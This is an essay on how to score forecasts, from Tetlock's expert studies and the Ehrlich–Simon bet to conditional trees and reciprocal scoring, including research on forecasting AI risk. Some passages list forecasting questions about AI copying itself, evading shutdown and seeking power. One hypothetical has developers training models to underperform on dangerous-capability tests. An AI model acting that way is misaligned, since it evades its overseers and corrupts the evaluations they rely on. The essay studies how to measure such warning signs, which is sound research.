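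Whether a group of experts looks skilful can depend on the baseline. In Tetlock's long study of political forecasts, the experts rated three possible outcomes for each question, such as economic growth below 1.75%, above 3.25% or in between. According to Collins, they barely beat a "chimp" that gives each outcome one third. They lost to simple rules that projected the recent past into the future. A forecaster who claims to have foreseen a trend should therefore have to beat a rule that extends it.

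Bueno de Mesquita (2010), in *Judging Judgment*, asks whether a method beats the available alternatives, whether its user tested it on outcomes unknown at the time, and whether other people can learn it. He is a political scientist who predicts policy decisions with game theory, and Tetlock had questioned his claim of a 90% hit rate, which was based on a CIA report. A hit rate means little without a baseline, because someone who predicts "no change" about a stable government may be right more than 90% of the time. His head-to-head comparisons are better evidence. On European Union decisions, his model had the advantage in 1994 but lost to other models in a larger test in 2006. In 2011 a new version beat them on the 2006 data, but the outcomes were known by then, so that win is weaker evidence by his own standard.

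Scoring forecasters on direction also requires counting false alarms. The economist Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that the stock market had predicted nine of the last five recessions. Anyone who counted only the recessions would give the market a perfect record, although four of its nine warnings were wrong. The experts in Tetlock's study also overestimated the probability of change from the status quo, according to LeCompte's review of *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book about the study. Counting only the upheavals that someone foresaw would therefore give too much credit to forecasters who predict upheaval too often.

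For a forecaster with many up-or-down calls, the economists Hashem Pesaran and Allan Timmermann published a test in 1992 that takes care of both problems. It compares the share of correct calls with the share that luck would produce, given how often the quantity rose and how often the forecaster said it would. With *y* for the share of periods in which it rose and *x* for the share in which the forecaster predicted a rise,

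Share correct by luck = *xy* + (1 − *x*)(1 − *y*)

The test divides the gap between the actual share of correct forecasts and the share expected by luck by the gap's standard error. A result above about 1.64 would come up by luck less than 5% of the time. If a price rises in 80 of 100 quarters and a forecaster predicts 90 rises, luck alone would give 74 correct forecasts on average. A forecaster who gets 76 right has a test statistic of 0.84, which is not good evidence of skill, and predicting a rise every quarter would have been right 80 times. If the price had risen in 50 quarters, and the forecaster had predicted 50 rises and been right in 66 of the 100 quarters, the statistic would be 3.2.

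The test gives no result for a commentator who predicts a crash every quarter. The gap and its standard error are both zero, so the calls contain no information about direction that the test could measure. The test also cannot evaluate a single large prediction, and it overstates the evidence when quarters move together.

### The Ehrlich and Simon wager

One well-known bet set a baseline and an end date from the start. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that population growth would outrun resources. The economist Julian Simon thought human ingenuity would keep making resources cheaper, and offered to bet on it. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Julian Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it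 if they cost less.

The world's population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. The basket lost more than half its value, so Ehrlich sent Julian Simon a cheque for $576.07.

The bet was a clean test of direction. Simon and Ehrlich agreed beforehand on the measure, the starting price and the day of resolution. The payment grew with the change in price, so the bet also scored the size of the change. It is less clear how much the result shows about resources in general, because it depended on the decade. Metal prices were high in 1980, after the inflation of the 1970s. A deep recession followed, and in 1985 the international cartel that had held up the price of tin collapsed. Economists who later recalculated the bet for every ten-year period since 1900 found that Ehrlich would have won roughly six times in ten. The investor Jeremy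 Grantham calculated that if the bet had run from 1980 to 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals.

So a ten-year price change is a weak test of either man's theory. If Ehrlich's view made a rise 80% likely and Julian Simon's made it 40% likely, which seems generous to both, the fall favours Simon by 3 to 1. That is useful evidence, but far from enough to settle whether population growth exhausts resources.

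Ehrlich didn't concede the larger point. He compared Julian Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says, as he passes the tenth floor, that things are going well so far. The comparison implies that Ehrlich's forecast was early rather than wrong, and that nothing could count against it until the predicted disaster was due. Ehrlich did better in 1995, when he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered a new bet on 15 trends over ten years, including global temperature. Both Ehrlich and Simon were willing to bet on direction, but each wanted to use his own measures. Simon declined the new bet, saying that most of the trends measured the state of the environment rather than how well people were living.

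### What experts say when they miss

Tetlock began collecting political forecasts in the 1980s and noticed that people rarely conceded an argument when events went against them. According to a report of a talk he gave to the Long Now Foundation (2007), liberals had been sure that Ronald Reagan was dangerous and conservatives that the Soviet Union was permanent, and both had explanations ready when Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and the Soviet Union later fell.

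He published two studies of such explanations in 1998, under the subtitle *I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right*. The participants were professional observers of world politics, and he also measured how strongly they preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions. In one study, he asked them about moments when history might have gone another way. They tended to reject these near misses when accepting them would have undermined their theory of the past. Someone who credits nuclear deterrence with keeping the peace, for example, has a reason to deny that the Cuban missile crisis almost ended in war.

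The other study asked experts about their own forecasts after the results were in, and this time those whose forecasts had failed readily accepted that history had nearly gone their way. In both studies the pattern was strongest among experts who most wanted simplicity and closure. The experts seem to have believed that history depends on small accidents, or that it doesn't, according to which belief protected them at the time, though either belief would be respectable in itself.

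The 2005 book draws on many more forecasts. Tetlock recruited 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living, and by 2003 had collected 82,361 forecasts from them (Tschoegl and Armstrong, 2007, *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*). He placed the experts on a scale from hedgehogs, who explain the world with one big idea, to foxes, who draw on many ideas and accept the contradictions. The terms come from an essay by the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Foxes forecast more accurately than hedgehogs, while years of experience didn't predict accuracy.

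LeCompte lists seven defences from the book. An expert can say that the forecast was right but at the wrong time, or that it almost came true. He can blame an unlikely outside shock or bad luck. He can also object that the test was unfair, that nobody can predict politics, or that his was the right mistake to make because erring the other way would have been worse. Niall Ferguson's remark that the 2010 inflation letter gave no date and Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he was wrong on timing but not direction would both fit Tetlock's list.

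Hedgehogs relied on these defences more than foxes did, partly because they made bolder forecasts and missed more often, so they had more to explain. But Tetlock also measured how far experts changed their minds. He asked them how likely they thought an outcome was if their own view of the situation was right, and how likely if it was wrong. He then used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to calculate how much their answers implied they should change their minds. After being wrong, foxes made 59% of that change and hedgehogs 19%. After being right, foxes made 60% and hedgehogs 80%.

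Suppose an expert is 80% sure of a theory, and an event occurs that he had called 20% likely if the theory was true and 80% likely if it was false. His confidence should drop to 50%. A typical fox's would drop to about 62%, and a typical hedgehog's to about 74%. Foxes give successes and surprises almost equal weight, while hedgehogs give successes four times as much weight as surprises. After a few of each, a hedgehog will therefore be surer of his theory than when he started, even if his record doesn't justify it.

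Experts often asked to be forgiven for a failed prediction because the event had nearly happened, but Collins notes that almost none of them suggested forgiving a rival's for the same reason.

### What partial credit changed

Because the defences might still have been true, Tetlock rescored the forecasts as if they were, with an adjustment for each kind of defence, and checked whether the hedgehogs then scored as well as the foxes.

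He used what he called fuzzy-set adjustments for near misses and wrong dates, after the branch of logic in which a statement can be partly true. When an event didn't happen but the expert has a defence, the adjustment moves the outcome from 0 part of the way towards 1. If a hedgehog gave 90% and a fox gave 60% to an event that didn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.81 and 0.36. Counting the event as half true lowers the scores to 0.16 and 0.01, which shrinks the gap between them by two thirds. The two tie only if the event counts as three-quarters true, which is an odd way to describe an event that didn't happen.

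If only the hedgehog asks for and gets the credit, the two forecasters tie when the event counts as only 30% true. So the result depends heavily on who can claim the credit. LeCompte reports that, across the whole study, credit for near misses narrowed the gap because hedgehogs had more misses to excuse, but only implausibly large adjustments closed it.

The other adjustments achieved less. One addressed the "right mistake" defence by reducing the penalty for errors in the direction the expert thought safer. It failed because the hedgehogs included extreme optimists as well as extreme pessimists, and both overestimated change. Allowing for the difficulty of the questions helped both hedgehogs and foxes, so their order stayed the same. The two groups disputed about equally often whether an event had really happened, so accepting their accounts changed little. Hedgehogs did give more forecasts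 of 0% and 100%, and one could argue that such forecasts deserve a bonus when correct, but no reasonable bonus made up for the ones that were wrong.

Some hedgehogs said that the study hadn't run long enough and that the big trends would prove them right. Tetlock replied, in Collins's account, that hedgehogs held opposite ideologies, so only a few of them could be right about the long run. This is a good defense of the finding about hedgehogs on average, but it doesn't show that a particular hedgehog is wrong, and a reader may be deciding whether to trust just one person with one big idea. Foxes also did better on the study's longer-range questions, where hedgehogs forecasting in their own field did especially badly, but those questions ended long before most big trends could play out. Tetlock later followed some forecasts for 25 years.

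Partial credit also rewards exaggeration if forecasters know about it in advance, because the score is no longer proper. A forecaster who believes an event is 30% likely, and expects a miss to count as half true, gets the best expected Brier score by reporting 65%. Rescoring old forecasts, as Tetlock did, avoids this problem because the experts couldn't have known about the partial credit when they made their forecasts.

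Tschoegl and Armstrong defend hedgehogs without asking for leniency. Tschoegl had spent six years in Tokyo forecasting the Japanese economy for a Swiss bank's clients, and saw that fund managers used several forecasters to learn the range of opinion as well as its middle. He and Armstrong suggest talking to four foxes, one pessimistic hedgehog and one optimistic hedgehog, and averaging their six forecasts. Under that rule, a hedgehog who drifts towards the consensus is useless, because the client already has foxes. They also cite experiments in which people arguing for their real beliefs made others think harder about opposing views than an appointed devil's advocate did.

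In Tetlock's data, the average of the hedgehogs' forecasts was about as accurate as the average of the foxes'. The hedgehogs' average beat 95% of individual hedgehogs because their extreme errors cancelled out, while the foxes' average beat about 70% of individual foxes. This is a reason to include hedgehogs from both sides of a question in a pool, but not to trust any one of them alone.

### Telling "I was early" from an excuse

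Sometimes a forecaster who missed a date really was early, as Herbert Simon was about chess. An observer in 1967 couldn't have known that Simon was early, but could have asked him some useful questions.

Credit for a forecaster who missed the date should depend partly on whether his confidence has fallen. A missed date is evidence against the event as well as the date, and if a forecaster gave probabilities for a range of dates, they imply how strong that evidence is. Ruth gave her event a 90% chance by 2035 and 99% by 2045. If it hasn't happened by the end of 2035, her own numbers imply a 90% chance that it will happen by 2045, so the probability that she was wrong about the event itself has risen from 1% to 10%. If she says in 2036 that she is as sure as ever and was merely early, she contradicts her original forecast. Omar's probability for 2045 should also have fallen, from 30% to about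 26%.

What happened in the meantime also matters. Calling a forecast "early" implies that the process it described was under way but running slower than expected. Chess programs kept improving through the 1960s and 1970s, which fits Simon's claim that he was early. Metal prices fell in the 1980s, contrary to Ehrlich's prediction. When they rose after 2000, many economists attributed the rise to China's industrial boom. Someone who had predicted higher prices because of population growth would need to show that population had much to do with it. Otherwise the forecast came true by coincidence, which can easily happen over a long enough period.

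An expert who blames a failed forecast on an outside shock, such as a coup, should also be able to name a shock that kept one of his other forecasts from failing, and should accept the same excuse from a rival. Tetlock's experts mostly failed this test. It is easy to run, because it only requires giving experts a list of other people's failed forecasts and asking them to mark the ones that deserve sympathy.

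When a deadline passes, the forecaster should give a new one, with a probability, and say what he would conclude if that passed too. One postponement may reflect an honest mistake about speed. After three or four, the next date deserves about as much belief as the earlier ones turned out to deserve. Ehrlich handled this well by offering a second bet, while the signatories who stood by their inflation letter in 2014 handled it badly because they didn't name a year.

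There is still a serious case for giving no credit at all. We know about Herbert Simon's prediction because computers did eventually win at chess. Suppose 1,000 people each predict a different breakthrough within ten years, and none arrives on time, but 100 arrive during the following fifty years. Those 100 forecasters will say that they were early and offer plausible explanations. The other 900 will have stopped mentioning their predictions. Anyone who learns about the group from its successes will think that missing a date is a minor fault in people with good judgment, when nine in ten of these people were simply wrong.

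People often pay forecasters for a date. A company that buys tungsten in 1980 because prices will rise "eventually" can go bankrupt even if the direction is right. Tetlock's foxes also stayed ahead of the hedgehogs after he had adjusted for every excuse he could think of, so it is fair to ask whether the adjustments are useful. A strict rule on timing is simpler and leaves forecasters no room to negotiate their results. They already have little reason to submit to a test. The economist Robin Hanson complains in Cato Unbound's *Designing Fair Tests for the Hedeghogs* (2011) that patrons of ambitious theories show little interest in funding contests large enough to attract the theories' prominent advocates, who can therefore keep claiming superior accuracy with little risk.

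These objections are strong against credit awarded after the fact, based on the forecaster's own account of why he missed. They are weaker against a direction score that fixes its baseline and last date in advance and counts all 1,000 forecasters, including the 900 who failed. Under that rule, Herbert Simon would have had to say in 1957 how likely a computer was to become chess champion by, say, 2007, and he would have waited forty years for his credit.

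## Conditional forecasts and intermediate indicators

Some forecasters can predict what an event will follow but not when it will happen. They can make a claim of the form "within two years of X, Y", which sets the deadline by a milestone instead of a calendar date. Suppose someone in 2026 expects cultivated meat to become cheaper than beef in 2028, and the world's cattle herd to shrink by a tenth within two years of that. If cultivated meat becomes cheaper in 2034 and the herd has shrunk by a tenth by 2036, the forecaster will have failed a question about whether the herd would shrink that much by 2030. But the forecaster was wrong only about when cultivated meat would become cheaper, and the forecast would still have helped a farmer who ignored the dates and watched the price.

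Conditional forecasts are popular in forecasting about AI. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) lists the top five questions on Metaculus in July 2024, and two of them begin "Five years after AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most mental work as well as people. One is whether an AI company will be a military power by then. Someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both answer without having to agree on the date.

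In a conditional forecast, the milestone needs resolution criteria as strict as the event's. Otherwise, a forecaster whose prediction fails can say that real AGI hasn't arrived, so the forecast's time limit hasn't begun. Like a claim about direction, a claim about a milestone needs a last date and a baseline. It also needs a rule for scoring the forecast if the event comes before the milestone.

### Scoring a forecast that has a condition

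A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another occurs, such as the probability that Y will happen within two years of X. If X happens, the forecast of Y gets an ordinary Brier or log score. If X doesn't happen, the scorer voids the forecast and leaves it out of the average. The forecaster still gets the best expected score by reporting what she believes, because the chance of X multiplies her expected penalty by the same factor whatever she reports. But she has less incentive to think hard about the forecast when X is unlikely. If X has a 1% chance of happening, an hour of research improves her expected score by a hundredth of what it would if X were certain.

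A forecaster could also fill her record with conditions that never come true, and so never be wrong. The remedy is to ask for the probability of X as well, and to score that forecast whether or not X happens. Suppose the cattle forecaster gave 80% to cheap meat by the end of 2028 and 90% to a smaller herd within two years of its arrival. Her log score for the first forecast is 1.61, which is poor. Eight years later she gets 0.11 for the second, which is good. Because each forecast has its own score, nobody has to decide whether she was right overall.

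Voiding forecasts whose condition isn't met is safe only if the forecaster can't influence the condition. Otherwise, she can sometimes improve her expected score by steering the decision toward a worse option. Suppose a government will adopt whichever of two policies has the higher forecast chance of success, and will score its adviser only on the policy it adopts. She believes that policy A has a 50% chance of working and policy B 10%. If she says so, the government adopts A and her expected Brier score is 0.25. If she says 0% for A and 10% for B, the government adopts B and her expected score improves to 0.09, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

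### Why a gap between two conditionals is not a causal effect

Forecasters often answer such questions in pairs, giving one probability for Y if X happens and another if it doesn't. The difference between the two can reflect the conditions that make X more likely, as well as any effect of X. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, and his colleagues used mask mandates in 2021 to show this. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a region is equally likely to face a severe or a mild wave of Covid, and that its government is more likely to require masks in a severe one.

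| Wave | Chance of a mandate | Chance of high deaths with a mandate | Chance of high deaths without one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Severe | 80% | 50% | 60% |
| Mild | 20% | 5% | 10% |

Masks save lives in both kinds of wave. But a forecaster who knows everything in the table should put the chance of high deaths at 41% if the government imposes a mandate and 20% if it doesn't, because a mandate suggests the wave is severe. Both forecasts are correct, but anyone who mistook the difference between them for the effect of masks would conclude that masks about double the chance of high deaths.

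A question about the effect has to hold the severity of the wave fixed, for instance by comparing regions that made different choices when their hospitals were equally full. Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened in a region if it had chosen differently. Karger and his colleagues proposed reciprocal scoring partly for questions with no observable answer. It rewards forecasters for accurately predicting another group's median forecast.

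Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues point out in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that a forecaster who would be more worried about AI after the United States had passed a set of AI regulations needn't think the regulations harmful. Alarming developments may have led to their passage. The researchers didn't tell forecasters whether to hold everything else equal, and most seem to have considered everything the condition would reveal about the world. The forecasts are therefore poor guides to policy but suitable for judging warning signs, which needn't cause the danger they indicate.

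### How far an indicator should move a belief

An intermediate indicator is an event that people can observe soon and that should shift belief about a distant one. Its strength depends on its likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the indicator is if the distant event is coming with how probable it is if the event isn't:

Likelihood ratio = P(indicator, given that the event will happen) / P(indicator, given that it won't)

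By Bayes' theorem, the new odds of the distant event are the old odds times this ratio.

Suppose a warning sign has a 60% chance of appearing by 2030 if a catastrophe will happen by 2100, and a 15% chance if it won't. Seeing the sign should then multiply a forecaster's odds of catastrophe by 60/15, or 4. Anna gives the catastrophe a 5% chance, which is odds of 1 to 19, and Viktor gives it 40%, or 2 to 3. If the sign appears, Anna's odds rise to 4 to 19 (about 17%) and Viktor's to 8 to 3 (about 73%). If it doesn't, both multiply their odds by 40/85, or about 0.47, and become less worried.

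| | Anna | Viktor | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 5% | 40% | 35 |
| Sign appears | 17% | 73% | 55 |
| Sign doesn't appear | 2.4% | 24% | 21 |

Anna and Viktor agree on what the sign means, but if it appeared, their forecasts would move further apart in percentage points. Their disagreement measured in odds would stay the same, with Viktor's odds still 12.7 times Anna's. Evidence that they interpret the same way brings their forecasts together only when there is enough of it to push both close to 0% or 100%.

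The sign still gives an onlooker some evidence about whom to trust, because Viktor thought it more likely. Averaged over futures with and without a catastrophe, Anna's beliefs imply a 17% chance that the sign appears, and Viktor's imply 33%. If it appears, the evidence favours Viktor by 1.9 to 1, and if it doesn't, the evidence favours Anna by 1.2 to 1.

An indicator can distinguish between two people only if they gave it different probabilities or would update on it differently. If both had given the sign 25%, they would get the same score on it whatever happened. If the result also wouldn't change either person's mind about the catastrophe, it would have no bearing on their dispute. People who start from different beliefs about the catastrophe, as Anna and Viktor do, but agree on how likely the sign is with and without it, must disagree about how likely the sign is overall, unless it is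 equally likely in both cases and therefore useless as an indicator.

### What an answer is worth

A high likelihood ratio isn't enough to make a question useful, because a dramatic sign that almost never appears will probably teach nobody anything. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research group whose studies Philip Tetlock co-writes, measures a question by its value of information. This is the average amount by which the answer would move a person's belief, weighted by how likely that person thinks each answer is. With *U* for the distant event and *C* for a "yes" on the indicator,

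Value of information = P(*C*) × D(P(*U* given *C*), P(*U*)) + P(not *C*) × D(P(*U* given not *C*), P(*U*))

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it equals the expected improvement in log score from moving from the old belief *p* to the new belief *q*, if *q* is right. A question that settles *U* completely has the largest possible value, −*p* ln *p* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). FRI reports each question's value as a percentage of that maximum, since someone who is already nearly certain has little left to learn.

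Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of Alice, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. She thinks it 35% likely that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and would raise her forecast to 28% if that happened. If it didn't, her forecast would have to fall to 15.7%, because the average of her two future beliefs, weighted by their probabilities, must equal her present 20%. The divergences of these two beliefs from her present one are 0.0184 and 0.0062, with a weighted average of 0.0104. The maximum for someone at 20% is 0.500, so learning the answer to the 2030 question is worth about 2% as much to her as learning whether the catastrophe will happen. Anna's and Viktor's imaginary sign would be worth 12% to her and 17% to him.

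The requirement that future beliefs average out to the present one also limits what people with low estimates can say. Someone who puts the probability of a catastrophe at 0.1% can't expect, with more than a 10% chance, to see a sign that would raise their estimate to 1%. If they say that nothing likely to happen by 2030 would alarm them much, they are being consistent, and not necessarily stubborn.

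### Conditional trees

FRI's method for finding good indicators begins with an interview of about an hour. McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters. Each interviewee first gave a probability that AI would cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. They then looked for events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by an early date, such as 2030, and would raise that probability a lot. They chose the best one and said what the probability of extinction would be if it happened. They then repeated the exercise for later dates, which typically produced a series of increasingly strong signs of danger.

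Question writers turned these signs into 75 questions with detailed resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each, and the researchers cut the list to 13, including two popular questions from Metaculus for comparison. The same eight then spent about 20 minutes per question, estimating the probability of a yes and the probability of extinction if the answer was yes. Eleven experts each answered a few randomly chosen questions.

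To build the tree, seven of the superforecasters judged all sixteen combinations of answers to four top questions. This matters because two signs that usually appear together provide less information than the sum of what each provides alone. If all four signs appeared, the group's average risk estimate would rise to 10.7 times its starting level, and if none did, it would fall to 0.3 times that level.

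The table shows how informative some of the questions were, as an average percentage of the maximum.

| Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 6.34% | Not asked |
| By 2030, AI systems keep many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2050, developers shut down an expensive AI because it sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
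| By 2070, no AI is both highly capable and aligned, meaning that it reliably does what people intend | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| By 2030, an AI passes the Turing test in a well-known bet | 0.27% | 0.15% |
| By 2030, AI buys over $1 million of goods or services a year on its own | 0.02% | 0.98% |

Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular questions from forecasting sites (p = 0.025). This is reasonable evidence for the method, although the sites hadn't been trying to find indicators of extinction. The evidence for the ranking of individual questions is much weaker, because no difference between any two was statistically significant. The second question in the table ranks where it does among superforecasters because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their probability of extinction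 from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

It is also hard to guess what other people would find informative. In the first round, FRI used colleagues who knew the worried experts well as stand-ins, and their rankings for 2030 ran opposite to the experts' own. As a check, the researchers had drawn the question about AI purchases at random from the bottom half of the list, and it came second among the experts' questions for 2030. The experts expected to learn more from questions resolving after 2030, which averaged 5.9% of the maximum, than from those resolving by 2030, which averaged 0.63%.

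Value of information measures how much people expect to change their minds, not how much they would learn. Someone with a mistaken theory of AI will rate the wrong signs highly. Testing the conditional forecasts themselves takes much longer. Metaculus' series *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets anyone forecast extinction by AI if each of four leading indicators does or doesn't appear, and it stays open until July 2100.

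### A search for questions that would settle the argument

In April and May 2023, FRI ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagreed about AI risk looked for short-term questions whose answers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 people in the worried group were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project. The two groups disagreed about how likely AI was to cause an existential catastrophe before 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

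The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project over eight weeks, and the median worried participant spent 31. They argued online and met in pairs on video calls, where each had to summarise the other's view. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side did, but hardly anyone had been persuaded. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring, shortly after the release of GPT-4.

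Scholars who try this format on other subjects also tend to keep their theories. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of participants in which about 34% said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

The participants and staff came up with about 250 ideas for questions. The group made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour each on four. For all 121 pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each question's value of discrimination, which is how much the pair's disagreement should shrink, on average, once they know the answer.

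The best question with a 2030 deadline was about METR, then called ARC Evals, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. It asked whether METR or a similar group would conclude that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade being switched off. The median worried participant gave this 25% and the median sceptic 1%. It was the most unifying question for 49 of the 121 pairs. The pair in the middle of the ranking, given the pseudonyms Blake and Yael, made these forecasts of catastrophe:

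| | Blake, sceptic | Yael, worried | Gap in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Rosenberg and colleagues used a compromise probability of 22% for "yes" and calculated that the answer would close about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 points out of 22.7. Yael would account for almost all of the movement, and the two would come closer only if the answer was no.

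Even that small gain depends on whose probability one uses. Yael gave "yes" 31.5%, which leaves the expected gap at 22.7 points, because a consistent person can't expect their own belief to fall on average. Blake gave it 15%, so he should expect the result to reassure Yael on average and shrink the gap to about 20.9 points. This difference makes the question a reasonable but weak test of the two forecasters. It will resolve by the end of 2030.

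Other questions failed for different reasons. Both groups gave a median forecast of 20% that American voters would split by party over whether AI was a top priority, and the median person in either group would have learned nothing about catastrophe from the answer. The same was true of whether the US economy would grow by 4% a year, a common subject in arguments about AI. Both groups gave a median forecast of 5% that someone would find a theoretical solution to AI alignment, so that question couldn't have shown which group forecasts better. But such a solution would have lowered the median worried participant's forecast of catastrophe from 25% to 2% and left the median sceptic's unchanged.

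Each side cared most about the opinions of people like itself. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the worried group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their estimates. Learning the answer to that second question would widen the middle pair's disagreement by about 10% on average. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)*, the institute's summary, notes that theoretical arguments rarely persuaded the sceptics but real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would have shifted their views.

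Part of the disagreement was about timing. Participants also forecast a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a steep fall in well-being. The worried group's median probability for at least one of these over the next thousand years was 40%, and the sceptics' was 30%. The worried group put 35% on the period before 2100, while the sceptics put 7.6% on that period, 12% on the following century and 20% on the years after that. (These are medians, so they don't add up exactly.) The median date given for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics. The groups still differed several hundredfold on the probability that AI would deliberately cause extinction by 2100, so they disagreed about more than timing. But people who expect trouble in the 22nd century and people who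 expect none will make similar forecasts for 2030, so indicators that resolve by then can do little to show which of them is right.

Short-range questions may be more useful than the 5% figure suggests. Rosenberg and colleagues tested them one at a time, and several answers together might do more, as the four signs in the conditional tree did. They may also have missed the best questions. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing the structure of another person's reasoning and filling in one's own probabilities, which could reveal disagreements that a shared list of questions misses. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, which favours reciprocal scoring, argues that even modest gains in knowledge about the next one to five years could save enormous numbers of lives in expectation. That is a good reason to ask short-range questions, but it doesn't make the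 answers any better at showing which camp to believe about 2100.

### Do people update as they said they would?

All of these measures rely on people's predictions of their own future beliefs, and those predictions may be unreliable. The worried participants mostly said that new AI policies would barely change their estimates, yet several lowered them during the project because policymakers had started to pay attention. In a ten-minute forecast, the median worried participant said that two AI disasters with rising death tolls by 2030 would raise the chance of catastrophe to 37%. After about an hour's thought on a version of the same question, the median answer was 17%, which was below the group's starting estimate. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

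The conditional-tree study gives another reason for doubt. Between July 2023 and spring 2024, two of the seven superforecasters who judged the combinations raised their estimates of the probability of extinction, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues couldn't tell whether the two had changed their estimates because of events or because of the exercise itself.

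A scorer can check this kind of consistency long before 2100. If the METR question resolves "no", Yael should be near 19% unless other news has moved her, in which case she should be able to name it. Tetlock's hedgehogs did badly on a similar check. Someone who states an update in advance and then makes it has shown that they can change their mind in response to evidence, though not that they are right about AI.

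### How proxies fail

An indicator is a proxy for the outcome, and it sometimes appears without the outcome following. For example, software beat most radiologists in a test on CT scans, but the job losses that Hinton had expected didn't happen. In such cases, the sign was more likely to appear without the outcome than people had thought. If Anna and Viktor's sign turned out to have a 45% chance of appearing without a catastrophe, instead of 15%, its likelihood ratio would be only 1.3. Its appearance would then raise Anna's probability of a catastrophe from 5% to 6.6% and Viktor's from 40% to 47%.

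The usual solution is to choose indicators closer to the harm. The superforecasters would hardly change their estimates if an AI passed the Turing test, but on average they would multiply those estimates by 23 if AI killed a million people and the response was ineffective. But they gave those deaths only a 6% chance by 2050, and a million deaths would be a late warning. Combining conditions can help. One of FRI's questions requires high spending on computing power, agreement among experts that alignment is very difficult, and too little political attention to safety, all at once. Each could easily occur in a safe world, but the combination is a stronger sign of danger.

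An indicator can also become less informative if people manipulate it. Suppose AI companies learn that everyone is watching one test for dangerous abilities, and train their models to do badly on it. If the warning sign now stays hidden in 80% of the futures that lead to catastrophe, instead of 40%, its absence should lower Viktor's estimate from 40% to only 39%, rather than to 24%. Outside testers, unpublished tests and signs that are expensive to fake make this manipulation harder. FRI's question about power-seeking AI counts an incident only if developers try to disable or destroy a system that cost more than $5 million. Nobody would do that to impress forecasters, although a company might keep a system running to avoid the publicity. A question that depends on what five named researchers say about their own estimates has no such protection, and most of the sceptics wouldn't have changed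 their minds over it anyway.

Finally, both sides may claim that the same result supports them. Participants in the adversarial collaboration forecast whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070. Ten said such growth would make them more worried about catastrophe, eight said less worried, and four said it would make no difference. Some saw it as proof of powerful and dangerous AI, and others as proof that people could control powerful AI well enough to profit from it. Both camps were split on this, so after a boom, members of each could say that events had confirmed their view.

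Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools negotiate reputational bets, in which each side commits in advance to how far a result should change its mind. Published scorecards, named after the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, are meant to encourage both sides to honour the bets. In the growth example, an advance commitment would show that the forecasters disagree about what growth means, and that a boom by itself can't settle the argument about danger. A boom would still be a good test of their growth forecasts. The median worried participant gave it a 43% chance and the median sceptic 2%, so a boom would favour the worried group's forecast by about 21 to 1, whatever either side then said about the danger. If there is no boom by 2070, the result will favour the sceptics' forecast by only 1.7 to 1.

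## Scoring forecasters against one another before the outcome is known

Even an intermediate indicator takes years to resolve. An organiser can score a forecast of other people's forecasts within days, because the answer exists as soon as everyone has submitted theirs. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes compared the stock market to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick, rather than the ones they find prettiest themselves. Similarly, forecasters win a contest in predicting forecasts by knowing what the others will say, so the contest can reward knowledge of the future only if the other forecasters have some.

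### Predicting the other group's median

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a contest of this kind for questions that nobody can answer soon, or ever. The organiser recruits people with strong forecasting records and splits them into groups that can't communicate with each other. Each person submits a forecast, knowing that the target is the other group's median. The organiser then pays each forecaster a prize that shrinks as the squared distance from that median grows:

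Reciprocal score = (forecast − other group's median)²

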